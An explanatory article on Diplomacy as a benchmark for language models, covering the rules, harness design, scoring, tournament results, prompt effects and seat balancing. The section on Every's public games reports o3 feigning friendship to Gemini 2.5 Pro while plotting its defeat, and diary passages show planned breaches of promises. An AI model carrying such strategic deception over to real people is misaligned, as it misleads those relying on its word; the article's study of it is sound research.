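# Diplomacy and other territory board games as tests of how language models behave strategically

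## The games and how language models are made to play them

Diplomacy is a strategy board game for seven players, set in Europe in the years before the First World War. Allan B. Calhamer designed it in 1954 and published it in 1959. Each player commands the armies and fleets of one great power, negotiates with the other six, and tries to win control of most of the continent. In recent years, researchers have had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the game. To do well, a model has to plan ahead, bargain with rivals in ordinary language, judge which of them to believe, and decide whether to keep its own word. The software saves every message and move, so researchers can compare what a model promised with what it did.

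In this research, a player is one instance of a language model that makes the decisions for one side. Its seat is its starting position, a country or state with its own neighbours and resources. The harness is the software that describes the board to the models in words, collects their messages and orders, and applies the rules.

### The rules of Diplomacy

The map divides Europe and its waters into provinces, and 34 of the land provinces are supply centres. Each supply centre supports one unit, an army or a fleet, so the number a power holds measures its strength. Under the official rulebook, Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), six powers begin with three centres and three units each, and Russia begins with four of each. The other 12 centres start without an owner. In the rulebook's sample game, the powers have taken all 12 by the end of the second year, and after that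 a power can gain a centre only by taking it from another power. A power that holds 18 of the 34 wins.

Chance plays no part after the players draw for countries. The game begins in 1901, and each year has a Spring turn and a Fall turn. Each turn opens with negotiation, in which players may tell each other anything, in public or in private, and no agreement is binding. Players then secretly write an order for each of their units and reveal them all at once.

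Players can order a unit to hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit, which means giving up its own move to add its strength to the other unit's attack or defence. They can also order a fleet at sea to convoy an army from one coast to another. After each Fall turn, players build or disband units to match the number of centres they control. A power can build only in original home centres that are empty and still under its control.

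All units have the same strength, and a province has room for only one. When equal forces try to enter the same province, none gets in. A single unit therefore cannot push another out without support.

### Why players need allies, and why they betray them

In a simple case from the rulebook, a German army holds Burgundy, in eastern France. France orders its army in Marseilles to move there and its army in Gascony to support the move. The attack has a strength of two and the defence a strength of one, so the German army must retreat or leave the board. If the army from Marseilles had attacked without support, the strengths would have been equal and neither army would have moved.

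If Germany uses an army in Munich to support the defence, the attack fails because each side has a strength of two. France needs a third unit, and if it has none within reach it must ask a neighbour for support. An English army in Belgium could provide it, because a unit can support another power's units as well as those of its own power. Who holds Burgundy then depends on England's order, so England can ask for something in return.

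An ally can also help by attacking one of the enemy's supporting units, which normally cancels its support even if the attack fails. The rulebook's sample game includes both kinds of help. In Spring 1902 Turkey attacks Rumania with a strength of two and fails, because Russia defends with three. In the Fall, one Austrian army supports the Turkish attack, and another attacks the Russian army in Galicia, canceling its support. Turkey cancels Russia's remaining support by attacking from Armenia. Turkey now has a strength of three against one and takes Rumania. Without the two Austrian orders, the strengths would have been two against two, and Russia would have kept the province.

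The same dependence makes betrayal profitable. Suppose France sends its units to the Burgundy front and leaves its home centre of Brest empty because England has promised to keep a fleet in the English Channel. On a Fall turn, the fleet sails into Brest instead. England gains a centre and the right to another unit. France must disband a unit unless it has gained a centre elsewhere, and it can no longer build at Brest. It learns of the move only when the players reveal their orders, too late to respond. Had France doubted England, it would have kept a unit at home, leaving one fewer at the front.

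A player can harm another by lying, without attacking. In another of the rulebook's examples, Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders the army to hold. Germany has ordered one unit into Prussia and a second into the space the first was leaving, so neither can move. Only one power can reach the 18 supply centers needed to win outright, so an ally who wants to do that has to break the alliance at some point, and benefits from doing so before the other does.

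### One turn of a language-model game

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, describe a harness that lets language models play the full game without special training. They also print most of the prompts that the harness sends to the models, so a reader can follow a turn from start to finish. The example here is Russia's turn in Spring 1901, when Russia has a fleet in Sevastopol and Turkey has one across the Black Sea in Ankara.

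A separate game engine keeps the true position, and the harness describes it in words: who owns each centre, where every unit stands and, for each of the player's own units, the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres to capture, with a route to each. The neighbours listed for the fleet in Sevastopol include Armenia, the Black Sea and Rumania, and its targets include Bulgaria, which nobody owns yet. Every, a media and software company that launched a livestream of such games in June 2025, similarly rebuilt the whole position as plain text, according to its *How We Made AI Diplomacy Work*.

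The player's private notes come next in the prompt. They consist of its current goals, its rating of each other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, and recent entries from a diary that no other player can read. The prompt also gives the year the game will end.

All the players then write messages at the same time, to one rival or to everybody. Duffy and colleagues' benchmark games have three rounds of messages per turn, while the rules in Every's *AI Diplomacy* allow each player up to five messages in a negotiation phase. For example, Russia might propose that both countries keep their fleets out of the Black Sea, and Turkey might accept.

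After the talks, the player writes a short summary of what the others agreed to, which moves it has promised, and whether it intends to carry them out. It also revises its goals and ratings. The instructions warn that the player will not have the full log of the talks when it chooses its orders, so anything the summary leaves out may be lost. The summary is also one of the first places where a planned deception can appear in the record. For example, Russia may write that it agreed to leave the Black Sea empty, and then that it will move its fleet there.

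The player then writes its reasoning and a list of orders in standard notation, such as "F SEV - BLA" for the fleet's move from Sevastopol to the Black Sea. The harness lists the legal orders to reduce errors, but in the baseline prompt this list covers only moves and support for the player's own units. Helping an ally by supporting its unit is therefore harder, because the player has to work out the order from the map.

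If a model takes longer than 30 seconds, or gives an answer that the software cannot read or the rules forbid, the harness tries again. If that fails, the unit holds or the player sends no messages by default. Depending on the model, the engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of orders in the benchmark games. A unit may therefore stand still because the model wrote its order badly, rather than because it planned cautiously.

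Finally the engine resolves the orders, and the same orders always give the same result. If Turkey has also sent its fleet to the Black Sea, as it does in the rulebook's sample game, the two fleets have equal strength and neither moves. Each player can now see that the other broke the agreement. The harness adds the orders and their outcomes to the history, the players deal with any retreats and builds, and the next turn begins.

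All this takes a lot of computation. Duffy and colleagues stop their games at 1925, which allows 50 turns. Each turn, each of the seven players gives five replies (three rounds of messages, one summary and one set of orders). A full game therefore needs 1,750 replies (7 × 5 × 50) if nobody drops out, not counting retreats and builds.

### Two kinds of memory

A language model retains nothing by itself between requests. A player's memory consists of text that the harness puts back into its prompt, and researchers use two kinds.

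The first is the notes that a player keeps within one game: the diary, the ratings, the goals and the summaries. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of language models trained on the game, reproduces several diary entries. In one from the opening turn, the player records a strong alliance with England against Germany and, in the next sentence, an agreement with Germany to keep Burgundy demilitarised. A player without such notes could hardly keep track of two contradictory arrangements. The harness discards the notes when the game ends.

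The second is the lessons a player carries between games. After a game the player writes down what it has learned, for example that a certain opening left it exposed or that a certain neighbour broke its word, and the harness inserts this text into the prompts of the next game. A series of games linked this way is called a campaign, and memory depth is the number of earlier games in it that a player's memories draw on.

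Players that keep notes only within a game can start every game afresh, so a researcher can treat ten games as ten separate trials. In a campaign, where notes carry over between games, the fifth game depends on the four before it. Neither kind of memory changes the model itself, as training does.

### How researchers score a game

A player wins outright by holding 18 supply centres. Outright wins are the clearest measure, but many games end without one, and about half of games among human players end in a draw. Counting wins also treats a strong second place the same as an early elimination. Survival, meaning that a player still holds at least one centre at the end, separates those two cases but overrates passive players. The final number of supply centres distinguishes more outcomes than wins or survival.

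Many researchers prefer a sum-of-squares score. To calculate it, square each player's final number of centres, then divide the player's own square by the sum of everyone's squares:

score = (own centres)² ÷ (sum of all players' squared centres)

Suppose a game stops with four players left, holding 12, 10, 7 and 5 centres. The squares are 144, 100, 49 and 25, which add up to 318.

| Final centres | Share of the 34 centres | Squared | Sum-of-squares score |
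|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 35% | 144 | 45% |
| 10 | 29% | 100 | 31% |
| 7 | 21% | 49 | 15% |
| 5 | 15% | 25 | 8% |

Squaring favours the leader, who holds about a third of the centres but gets nearly half of the score. The seven players' scores in a game add up to 100 per cent, so the average is always one seventh, or about 14 per cent, and a model that scores well above that over many games is doing better than an equal share. The score also depends on how the other centres are divided among the rivals. If the leader still had 12 centres but the six others had 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, its score would rise to 144/226, about 64 per cent.

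Duffy and colleagues use their own measure, the Game Score, which adds the year to which a player survives, its number of centres at that point and, for a winner, the years left before the game's final year. Their published scores are consistent with counting years from 1900. A player that reaches 1925 with 10 centres then scores 35, one that loses its last centre in 1912 scores 12, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53. A year of survival is worth as much as a supply centre, so a small power that keeps three centres until 1925 scores 28. Its sum-of-squares score would be under 3 per cent in a game that ends with players on 12, 10, 9 and 3 centres. Two studies using these different measures could therefore rank the players in the same games differently.

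### Why researchers chose these games

Diplomacy has seven players whose interests partly agree and partly conflict, so a player has to cooperate with people it will later need to defeat. Most tests of language models instead pose a question with a known answer, and most classic games for computers, such as chess, set two players directly against each other. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) points out that private talks do not bind anyone's moves, so trust built over many turns can decide a game. Promises can also be checked against orders. If a player writes that it will stay out of Burgundy, its next set of orders shows whether it kept its promise. Every's team wanted to know whether models built as faithful assistants would keep their word under competition. Duffy and colleagues add that the rules give an objective result and that the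 game is too open-ended to solve from memory. The claim about memory is more likely to hold for the middle of a game than for its first turns, because hobby players have been writing about Diplomacy in fanzines and online for decades, and a model may well have read some of it.

Researchers also change the game to suit their question. Messages between players are called press, and the game described so far, with free negotiation, is full-press Diplomacy. In no-press play, which hobbyists call Gunboat, players exchange no messages. Meta AI built agents for both forms in 2022, Diplodocus for Gunboat and Cicero for the full game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that Gunboat players still communicate to some extent, by using moves to signal their intentions. Running the same models with and without press gives a rough idea of how much of their success comes from negotiation.

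Other variants replace the map. Renegade Game Studios' *Era of Empire* is an official version set in the 19th century, in which a solo victory requires 22 centres. One experiment with language models uses a map of the seven states of China's Warring States period. A new map makes memorised openings less useful, but nobody knows in advance how strong each starting position is. Welfare Diplomacy changes the goal by rewarding players for keeping fewer units than their centres allow.

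The rule change that most often affects language-model studies is a fixed end to the game. In *New Rulebook Edition*, a webDiplomacy forum discussion, Cohen compared the 2023 rulebook with the 2008 edition and found that the newer one had added endings by turn limit and by time limit. Under a turn limit, the game might stop after Fall 1907, and the player with the most centres wins, possibly with far fewer than 18. Researchers need a limit to control costs, but it changes what a sensible player should do. A player that betrays an ally in 1905 faces years of possible retaliation, but nobody can retaliate for a betrayal on the last Fall turn. A player whose prompt states the final year therefore has good reason to take a centre from its closest partner on that turn.

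## Tournaments between different models

The most direct way to compare language models at Diplomacy is to have them play each other and see which ends with the most supply centres. Three teams published such games in 2025. The company Every ran public games with a changing set of models, while Duffy and colleagues tested one model at a time against identical opponents. A team from Princeton University and the University of Texas at Austin included Diplomacy in a broader benchmark of planning and negotiation. All three reported large differences between models, and the last two also showed how much those differences depend on the prompt and on whether the players can talk.

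### Every's public games

The seven players in each of Every's livestreamed games came from a list of 18 models. The list included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1, as well as smaller models such as Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You* (2025) describes dozens of games, some lasting 36 hours. Playing Italy, o3 assured Germany (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of its friendship for more than 40 game years while working to defeat it. When Gemini 2.5 Pro looked likely to win, o3 organised a coalition against it, secretly kept it from elimination, and then won. The Claude models kept seeking peace even when that meant losing. QwQ-32B wrote 300-word messages and was eliminated early. DeepSeek's R1 opened one game by threatening to burn a rival's fleet, and its manner changed with the country it played.

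The newsletter Every concluded that the most successful models lied and betrayed other players. It supports this with stories but gives no scores or count of wins for each model. Testing the claim would require knowing how often the losing models lied. The set of models also changed between games, so a model might have done well because it drew weak rivals or a strong country. The stories show that o3 could keep up a deception over a very long game, but they aren't enough to rank the models.

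### One model at a time against the same opponents

Alexander Duffy, who built Every's games, then worked with other researchers on a version designed for measurement. They released it in August 2025 and published it in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, a large annual AI meeting, in March 2026.

In Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, the model under test always plays France, and Devstral-Small plays the other six powers. Devstral-Small is an open model from Mistral AI with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Each tested model plays 20 games, up to the game year 1925. The fixed seat and opponents make the comparison fairer, but the results only show how well a model plays France against six weak players.

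The table gives the average Game Score, which adds years survived, centres held and a bonus for an early win. The last column gives each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

| Model | Game Score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
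| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

France scores 25 plus its number of centres if it lasts until 1925 without winning, and at least 43 if it wins outright. Gemma's average of 29.4 is therefore about what France would score by surviving with four centres, one more than it has at the start. o3's average is close to the score for a win, so o3 must have won a good share of its games or come close in most of them.

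The table separates a strong group from a weak one fairly well. It can't establish the order within the strong group, because the top six models are all within 3.1 points of each other, which is o3's margin of error. Duffy and colleagues suggest running more or longer games to separate them, but testing one model already cost between $15 for Mistral-Small and $250 for o3.

They conclude that larger models play better. The average scores of their size groups support this, but there are exceptions. Llama 3.3 70B, which they class as small, scored almost three points more than Qwen3-235B, which they class as large. They also report a correlation of 0.65 between the Game Score and the Chatbot Arena rating, so the rating accounts for about 42% of the variation in Diplomacy scores. Llama 3.3 70B has the lowest rating of the 12 models but came sixth in Diplomacy.

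### How the board text got small models through a game

Duffy recalls in Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* that the models could barely play at first. Duffy and colleagues identified three obstacles: the description of the position was too complex, the models left too many units standing still, and many of their support orders were invalid.

Their first remedy was to describe the board unit by unit, with each unit's routes to the nearest enemy units and uncaptured centres. The software calculates these routes separately for armies and fleets, since an army can't cross water without a convoy. A model no longer has to reconstruct the map from a list of names, so the harness does some of the map reading that a human player would do.

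The researchers then tested further changes one at a time. For the first three in the table below, Devstral-Small played every seat and they replayed the same turn many times. The last three are changes to the instructions about how boldly to play, and their figures are for Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model.

| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Add a short list of possible moves after the detailed description | More orders succeed |
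| Explain support orders and give 12 examples | More orders succeed, but mainly moves; support orders hardly improve |
| Leave out the record of earlier orders | More orders succeed |
| Version 1: set an order of priorities, own attacks first | Hold orders fall from 58.9% to 45.8% |
| Version 2: call nearly every hold a waste and praise even failed attacks | Hold orders fall to 40.8% |
| Version 3: insist on attack and require a target number of captures | Hold orders fall to 24.1%; moves reach 66.1% |

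The first three changes worked best in combination. Leaving out the earlier orders helped, even though it gave the models less information. Duffy and colleagues tried this because they had noticed the orders from previous turns influencing the models' new ones. The explanation of support orders unexpectedly made ordinary moves succeed more often.

A legal move can still fail when another unit blocks it, so the experiments show that the models' orders succeeded more often, but not how much of the gain came from fewer illegal orders. A model with 24 billion parameters could now play a full game through to a win for about one dollar.

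### What a bolder prompt does to the results

The instructions in the three versions of the bolder prompt were much the same but grew more forceful. Version 3 included a statement that holding meant a win rate of zero and the line "Your units are conquistadors, not castle guards." It also added examples of support orders. Move orders succeeded more often with each version, and Mistral-Small's support orders succeeded 18 per cent more often under Version 3.

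Changing the prompt affected results by more than most of the gaps in the ranking. Playing France with Version 3 of the prompt, Devstral-Small captured nearly twice as many centres as with the baseline prompt, and won nine games out of ten instead of three. Mistral-Small's score of 31.1 in the ranking corresponds to about six centres in 1925. If a new prompt also doubled its centres, it would score about 37 and move from eleventh place to seventh.

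Part of this gain probably depends on the opponents. Many small models order more than half of their units to hold, so an all-out attack meets little resistance and seldom brings a counter-attack. Against players who punish an empty home centre, the same instructions could easily lose games. Version 3's claim about holding is false for Diplomacy in general, since holding can defend a centre against a real threat.

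Duffy and colleagues used the simpler baseline prompt for the ranking, to see how the models behave by default. Even that prompt isn't neutral, because it tells each player to expand aggressively and avoid passive holds. A model that follows instructions closely will gain more from these lines than one that doesn't.

In its follow-up, Every compared models under both the basic and the aggressive prompt, again over 20 games as France against weaker opponents. o3 led overall, but the ranking depended on the prompt. GPT-5 played poorly with the basic prompt and became a strong contender with the aggressive one. Claude Sonnet 4, with a million-token context window, was the best player with the basic prompt.

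Rankings from these tournaments apply to a model together with its harness. The company Every made use of this when it announced Battle of the Bots, a tournament in which people would compete by writing the prompts for their players.

### SPIN-Bench: playing alone, then with others

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began with a much easier test, in which one model played France without messages and the other six powers never moved or built. France had 20 years to reach 18 centres. OpenAI's o1-preview did so in 7 years, a human player in 8, o1 in 10 and GPT-4o in 16. Seven other models failed. DeepSeek-R1 ended with 16 centres, GPT-4-turbo with 14, o3-mini with 13, Claude 3.5 Haiku with 11, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 9, o1-mini with 8 and GPT-4o-mini with 6.

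France starts with three centres, and 12 others start with no owner or defender, so it could reach 15 without dislodging a unit. The remaining centres are the rivals' home centres, each occupied by a unit from the start, and taking one requires a supported attack. Six of the seven models that failed didn't reach 15. Some, including o1-mini, couldn't attack other powers' units.

The prompt also affected how well GPT-4o played. The standard version guides the model through its decision step by step and, before it gives orders, makes it fill in a form listing its units, the provinces it can attack, and how many units each attack needs. With both aids, GPT-4o won in 16 years with 19 centres. Without the step-by-step guidance it had 17 centres after 20 years, and without either aid it had 15. Each result comes from one game, so the differences could partly be luck, but the results fall in the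 expected order.

Yao and colleagues then put several models on the board together. The models were always fewer than the powers, so most models played more than one, and the tested model's share of the map varied between settings. The researchers played each setting once without messages and once with them. The table shows the tested model's final centres in that order.

| Models in the game | Tested model's countries | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
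|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Italy, Russia, Turkey | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| 3 | Russia, Turkey | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| 4 | Russia | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| 5 | Germany | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

Of the three models, o1 came first in all four settings when players could not send messages, and GPT-4o came first in all four when they could. Because the same reversal occurred in four settings, it is harder to attribute to chance than the result of a single game.

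### Why talking changes the order

Yao and colleagues think that negotiation disturbs the reasoning of strong planners such as o1, which must keep track of promises and alliances while they plan. Their own figures on orders fit this poorly, because worse reasoning should have made more of o1's orders fail. With messages, the success rates of its moves, its attacks and its support for its own units did not fall in any of the four settings. In the game with four models, the success rate of its attacks rose from 44 to 83 per cent.

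The number of attacks did fall. In the same game, o1 tried 64 attacks without messages and 12 with them. Some of that drop follows from having fewer units, since a power that gains fewer centres gives fewer orders. But o1's move orders fell by only about half, while its attacks fell by four-fifths. It also sent about nine messages urging peace for every one urging conflict, a far higher ratio than any other model in the study. It may have made peace with its neighbours and then left them alone. Or its rivals, once they could talk, may have agreed to leave one another alone and turned on the strongest power.

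Duffy and colleagues suspected something similar of o3. Its neighbours rated it unusually warmly for a power of its size, and they wondered whether good relations made it reluctant to take territory from its friends. They repeated the benchmark without messages for o3 and Kimi-K2. o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points with messages, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.79), to 3.1 points without them (p = 0.021).

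This is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because each p-value tests the gap between two models under one set of rules, not whether that gap changed between the rules. Together with the o1 results, though, it gives fair reason to expect that rankings from games with and without messages will differ, and that the strongest planners will lose the most when messages are allowed.

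### What a low score can mean

A model can finish low in a tournament for at least two reasons besides poor planning, although people tend to read the rankings as measures of strategic ability.

Illegal orders may explain part of the gap between models. In the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues, 6 to 14 per cent of orders were rejected, so a power with eight units would lose about one order every one or two turns. As a power gains units, its prompt gets longer and most models make more mistakes. o3 and its stronger version o3-pro made hardly any more errors as their armies grew, which gave them an advantage when a leader needs to finish the game. Yao and colleagues reduced the problem by listing every legal order and letting a model retry an illegal one up to ten times. Large gaps between models remained, so illegal orders can't be the whole explanation.

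A model may also know how to attack but not try. The best evidence is that Devstral-Small went from three wins to nine after its prompt changed, which it could hardly have done if it had no idea how to capture centres. The evidence isn't clean, because Version 3 of the prompt both encouraged the model and taught it about support orders. Still, a model that holds half its units by default will look much weaker in a tournament than it can be.

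The third possibility is that the model can't plan. The solo test in SPIN-Bench comes closest to isolating planning, since there are no rivals to misjudge, no messages to handle and 20 game years to work in. Yao and colleagues also questioned the models about positions. Nearly all of them could identify who held a province and which provinces bordered it. They did much worse when asked which provinces a power could attack and how many units it would need, which takes several steps of reasoning.

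The same weakness shows in the support orders, which require two units to act together. Across the eight games that each model played as the tested model, between 44 and 49 per cent of o1's orders supporting its own attacks succeeded, compared with between 14 and 30 per cent for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. o1's rate was higher regardless of how many models were in the game and whether they could talk. This success rate is a more stable measure of planning than the final number of centres, by which o1 looks best in half the games and worse than GPT-4o in the other half.

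In those 24 games the models gave about 2,600 orders supporting their own attacks and only 68 supporting another power's. They often talked about alliances but seldom attacked together, although joint attacks are the main benefit of an ally in Diplomacy. The baseline prompt of Duffy and colleagues might explain such a result, because it doesn't list the support a unit can give to another power's units. SPIN-Bench lists every legal order, so the models there were shown these options and seldom chose them.

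Duffy and colleagues go further than the evidence allows when they argue, from the fact that even small models can complete a game, that strategic reasoning emerges without special training. Completing a game takes little strategy, since a player whose units hold every turn also reaches 1925 if nobody attacks it, and the harness orders holds for a model that fails to answer properly. The improvement from prompt to prompt is better evidence that small models have some strategic skill.

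### Results with newer models

All the models in these rankings date from 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced most of them, so the absolute figures, such as the share of illegal orders or the hold rates of small models, may be well out of date. In September 2026, Every updated its article, but its list of players still includes no model released after the first half of 2025. The 2026 conference version of the paper by Duffy and colleagues also covers the older models.

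The most recent table is on CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, a page that collects public benchmark results for 15 models. Its percentages are normalised scores, not the share of games won. Google's Gemini 3 Pro is first with 60 per cent, followed by o3 and Grok 4 Fast with 58, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 57. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 55 per cent, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning 54, and o4-mini 45. The table lists the best public result for each model, but doesn't give the country it played, its opponents or the number of games.

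o3 ranks near the top, ahead of several models released months later. This may mean that general progress doesn't carry over to Diplomacy, but it could as easily come from using each model's best result, which favours models that people have tested more often. The newest models near the top, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025. There appears to be no Diplomacy tournament among models released in 2026 whose organisers have published both the method and the results.

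## Who plays which seat, and against whom

The countries in Diplomacy are not equally strong, and a model that does well against one set of rivals may do badly against another. A tournament score therefore depends partly on the model's country and opponents, and a fair comparison has to account for both.

### How unequal the countries are

Hobbyists have counted the results of tens of thousands of games between people. *The Strongest Country on the Diplomacy Map, Revisited* (Black, 2017) reprints B. M. Powell's collection of games that ended between 1963 and 2000, most of them played by post. Burton, in *The Statistician*, counted e-mail games refereed by a program. A webDiplomacy user posted figures from that site's database in a forum discussion, *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?* (2021). The table gives the percentage of games that each country won outright.

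| Country | Powell's collection (3,621 games) | Burton, full press (4,516) | Burton, no press (4,262) | webDiplomacy (37,831) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| England | 8.1 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| France | 9.8 | 7.5 | 13.2 | 9.5 |
| Germany | 8.9 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 7.9 |
| Italy | 6.0 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| Russia | 12.2 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| Turkey | 8.8 | 6.3 | 10.1 | 10.8 |

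Each column adds up to well under 100 because many games ended in draws. Italy won least often in all four columns. Russia won most often in three, but in games without messages France was far ahead and won 2.4 times as often as Italy. A later instalment of *The Statistician*, which uses more games, has the same pattern.

Burton found that the countries' chances are more equal when players can talk. He thinks Russia is hurt most when they can't, because it is the only power that can't be sure of gaining an unowned centre in the first year without negotiating. *across board*, an essay on the shape of the game, argues that countries at the edges and corners of the map are more likely than central ones to be well placed when only four powers remain.

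The ranking of the powers also depends on the scoring. If the players in a draw share one point equally, France overtakes Russia in Burton's full-press games, with 17.1 per cent of the points to Russia's 15.3.

A country's strength also depends on who is playing. The webDiplomacy user looked separately at 295 games with high stakes, which attract experienced players. Germany won most often, and Russia had the fewest draws. With only 14 wins for Germany and 6 for Italy, the ranking is uncertain. Still, others in the discussion gave good reasons to expect the ranking to change with experience. One argued that figures from all games mostly show which countries are easy for beginners. Another had heard that Russia did so well in the postal era partly because it gained most when other players failed to send in their orders.

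A language model that often gives illegal orders could help its neighbours much as an absent human player does, because a unit usually holds when its order is illegal.

In another forum discussion, *What is the best country in bot games?*, one player reports the results of 133 games against webDiplomacy's bots, 19 with each country. The player won 12 as Turkey, 11 as Italy, 9 as France, 7 as Germany, 5 each as England and Russia, and 3 as Austria. Italy, the weakest country in games between humans, came second. The player says the bot playing Italy tends to attack Austria, and habits like that can make a neighbouring country easier or harder to play.

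Researchers therefore can't just use the human figures to correct a model's score. They could measure seat effects by having seven copies of one model play each other many times. Because the copies are equally skilled, any lasting difference between the countries' results would come from the seats. The result would apply only to games among copies of that model under that harness.

### Fixed, random and rotated seats

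Suppose one seat wins 20 per cent of games and another wins 8 per cent, whoever plays them. If two equally good models each keep one of these seats for a whole tournament, one will appear 2.5 times as successful as the other, and playing more games will make this false result look more certain. If they swap seats halfway through, each will win 14 per cent of games on average.

Fixed seats do less harm when all the tested models play the same one, as in the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues, which always seats the tested model as France. France's advantage raises all the scores and can't by itself favour one model. Duffy and colleagues fixed the seat to reduce the large random variation between games. But a model that plays France well may play Austria poorly, which has enemies on several sides from the start, and they recommend testing all seven powers.

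Fixed seats are a bigger problem when a model's seat changes between setups along with something else. In SPIN-Bench, o1 did worse in games among five models than among four, but its country also changed from Russia to Germany, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the extra rival. The experiment on the Warring States map also used fixed seats, which limits what it can show about differences between the models.

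Random seating removes the bias on average, but slowly. If seven models draw seats at random for seven games, the chance that a particular model plays every country once is only 0.6 per cent. On average it plays between four and five different countries. Even after 21 games there is a 4 per cent chance that it has never played France. Over hundreds of games these imbalances even out, but most studies with language models include a few dozen games at most.

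Rotating the seats ensures that no model gets an easier set of countries than another. The seven models start in some order, and each moves on by one seat after every game, so after seven games each has played every country exactly once. Duffy and colleagues ran 20 games per model. With 21, they could have had each model play every country three times.

### Balancing the neighbours

Simple rotation has a flaw, which is that it can keep each model between the same two opponents in every game. For example, the countries can be arranged in a ring in which each borders or closely faces the next: England, France, Italy, Austria, Turkey, Russia, Germany and back to England. If models A to G start in that order and each moves one country along the ring after every game, A plays France and B plays Italy in the second game, then A plays Italy and B plays Austria in the third. A sits between G and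 B in all seven games.

This matters because a power's result in Diplomacy depends mostly on its neighbours, who are the first to attack it and its first possible allies. *Designing a Map Variant* says that a balanced map needs at least three neighbours within striking distance of every power, since a power with only one has little choice but to attack it. If B breaks its word in every game, A suffers each time, while D, three places away, may hardly be affected. A could finish below D for that reason alone, even though each has played every country.

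The complete solution is to play one game with every possible seating of the seven models, which takes 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 games. Every pair of models would occupy every pair of countries equally often, and every model would meet every combination of neighbours. But o3's games against six small models cost about $12.50 each, so 5,040 of them would cost about $63,000, and games with several expensive models would cost much more.

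Most of the benefit is available for far less, if the aim is only to balance pairs of models. Three different starting orders are enough, with a full rotation of seven games from each:

| Games | England | France | Italy | Austria | Turkey | Russia | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 start with | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
| 8–14 start with | A | E | B | F | C | G | D |
| 15–21 start with | A | F | D | B | G | E | C |

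The order for game 8 comes from placing the models on every second seat around the ring, and the order for game 15 from placing them on every third. A sits beside B and G in the first seven games, beside E and D in the next seven, and beside F and C in the last seven. Overall, each model sits beside each of its six rivals in seven games.

After these 21 games, every pair of models has met once across every pair of countries. For example, A and B have played France and Germany against each other once, but they have not swapped countries. Another 21 games with all three orders reversed would add the swapped roles, for a total of 42.

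Even 42 games don't balance groups of three models. For example, model A never sits between B and D in the ring, and having both as neighbours might be worse for A than having only one of them. Researchers can also assign the letters to models at random, so that their choices don't favour any model.

### One player against six copies

Opponents are as much a part of the test as seats. A common design puts one player against six copies of another. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) used it in *DipLLM* to test a language model they had trained for no-press Diplomacy. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and trained it on positions and moves from an older Diplomacy program, giving more weight to the moves that a search program rated highly.

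In each test game, one agent controls a single power and copies of another agent control the other six. The researchers average the results over many games. If the two agents are equally good, the lone player should get one seventh of the sum-of-squares score, about 14.3 per cent, so that is the baseline for every result.

They also drew the two agents at random from a larger population and averaged the results. DipLLM's score varied enormously with the opponents:

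| DipLLM's opponents | Sum-of-squares score | Outright wins |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o | 60.7% | 69.7% |
| Six copies of DipNet, trained to imitate human players | 29.4% | 25.2% |
| Cicero and three weaker Diplomacy programs | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| Six copies, probably of Cicero | 16.7% | 13.1% |

The opponent in the last row is DipNet according to the paper's text and Cicero according to the table's caption. Cicero is more likely, because the score of 13.1 per cent is far below the 29.4 per cent against DipNet. But Xu and colleagues report elsewhere that DipLLM won more than an equal share of its games against Cicero, and 13.1 per cent is slightly less than an equal share.

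The main result is that DipLLM surpassed Cicero in the mixed population, by 23.0 per cent to 20.8. Cicero played those games without the search step that normally helps it choose moves, and without messages, although Meta AI built it to negotiate. Xu and colleagues also tested DipLLM against Cicero with search, and report that DipLLM stayed ahead.

They also left two weak language-model agents out of the population to keep it competitive. This is reasonable, but it affects the ranking, because an agent that is especially good at exploiting weak players would have gained more from their presence than one that plays solidly against everyone.

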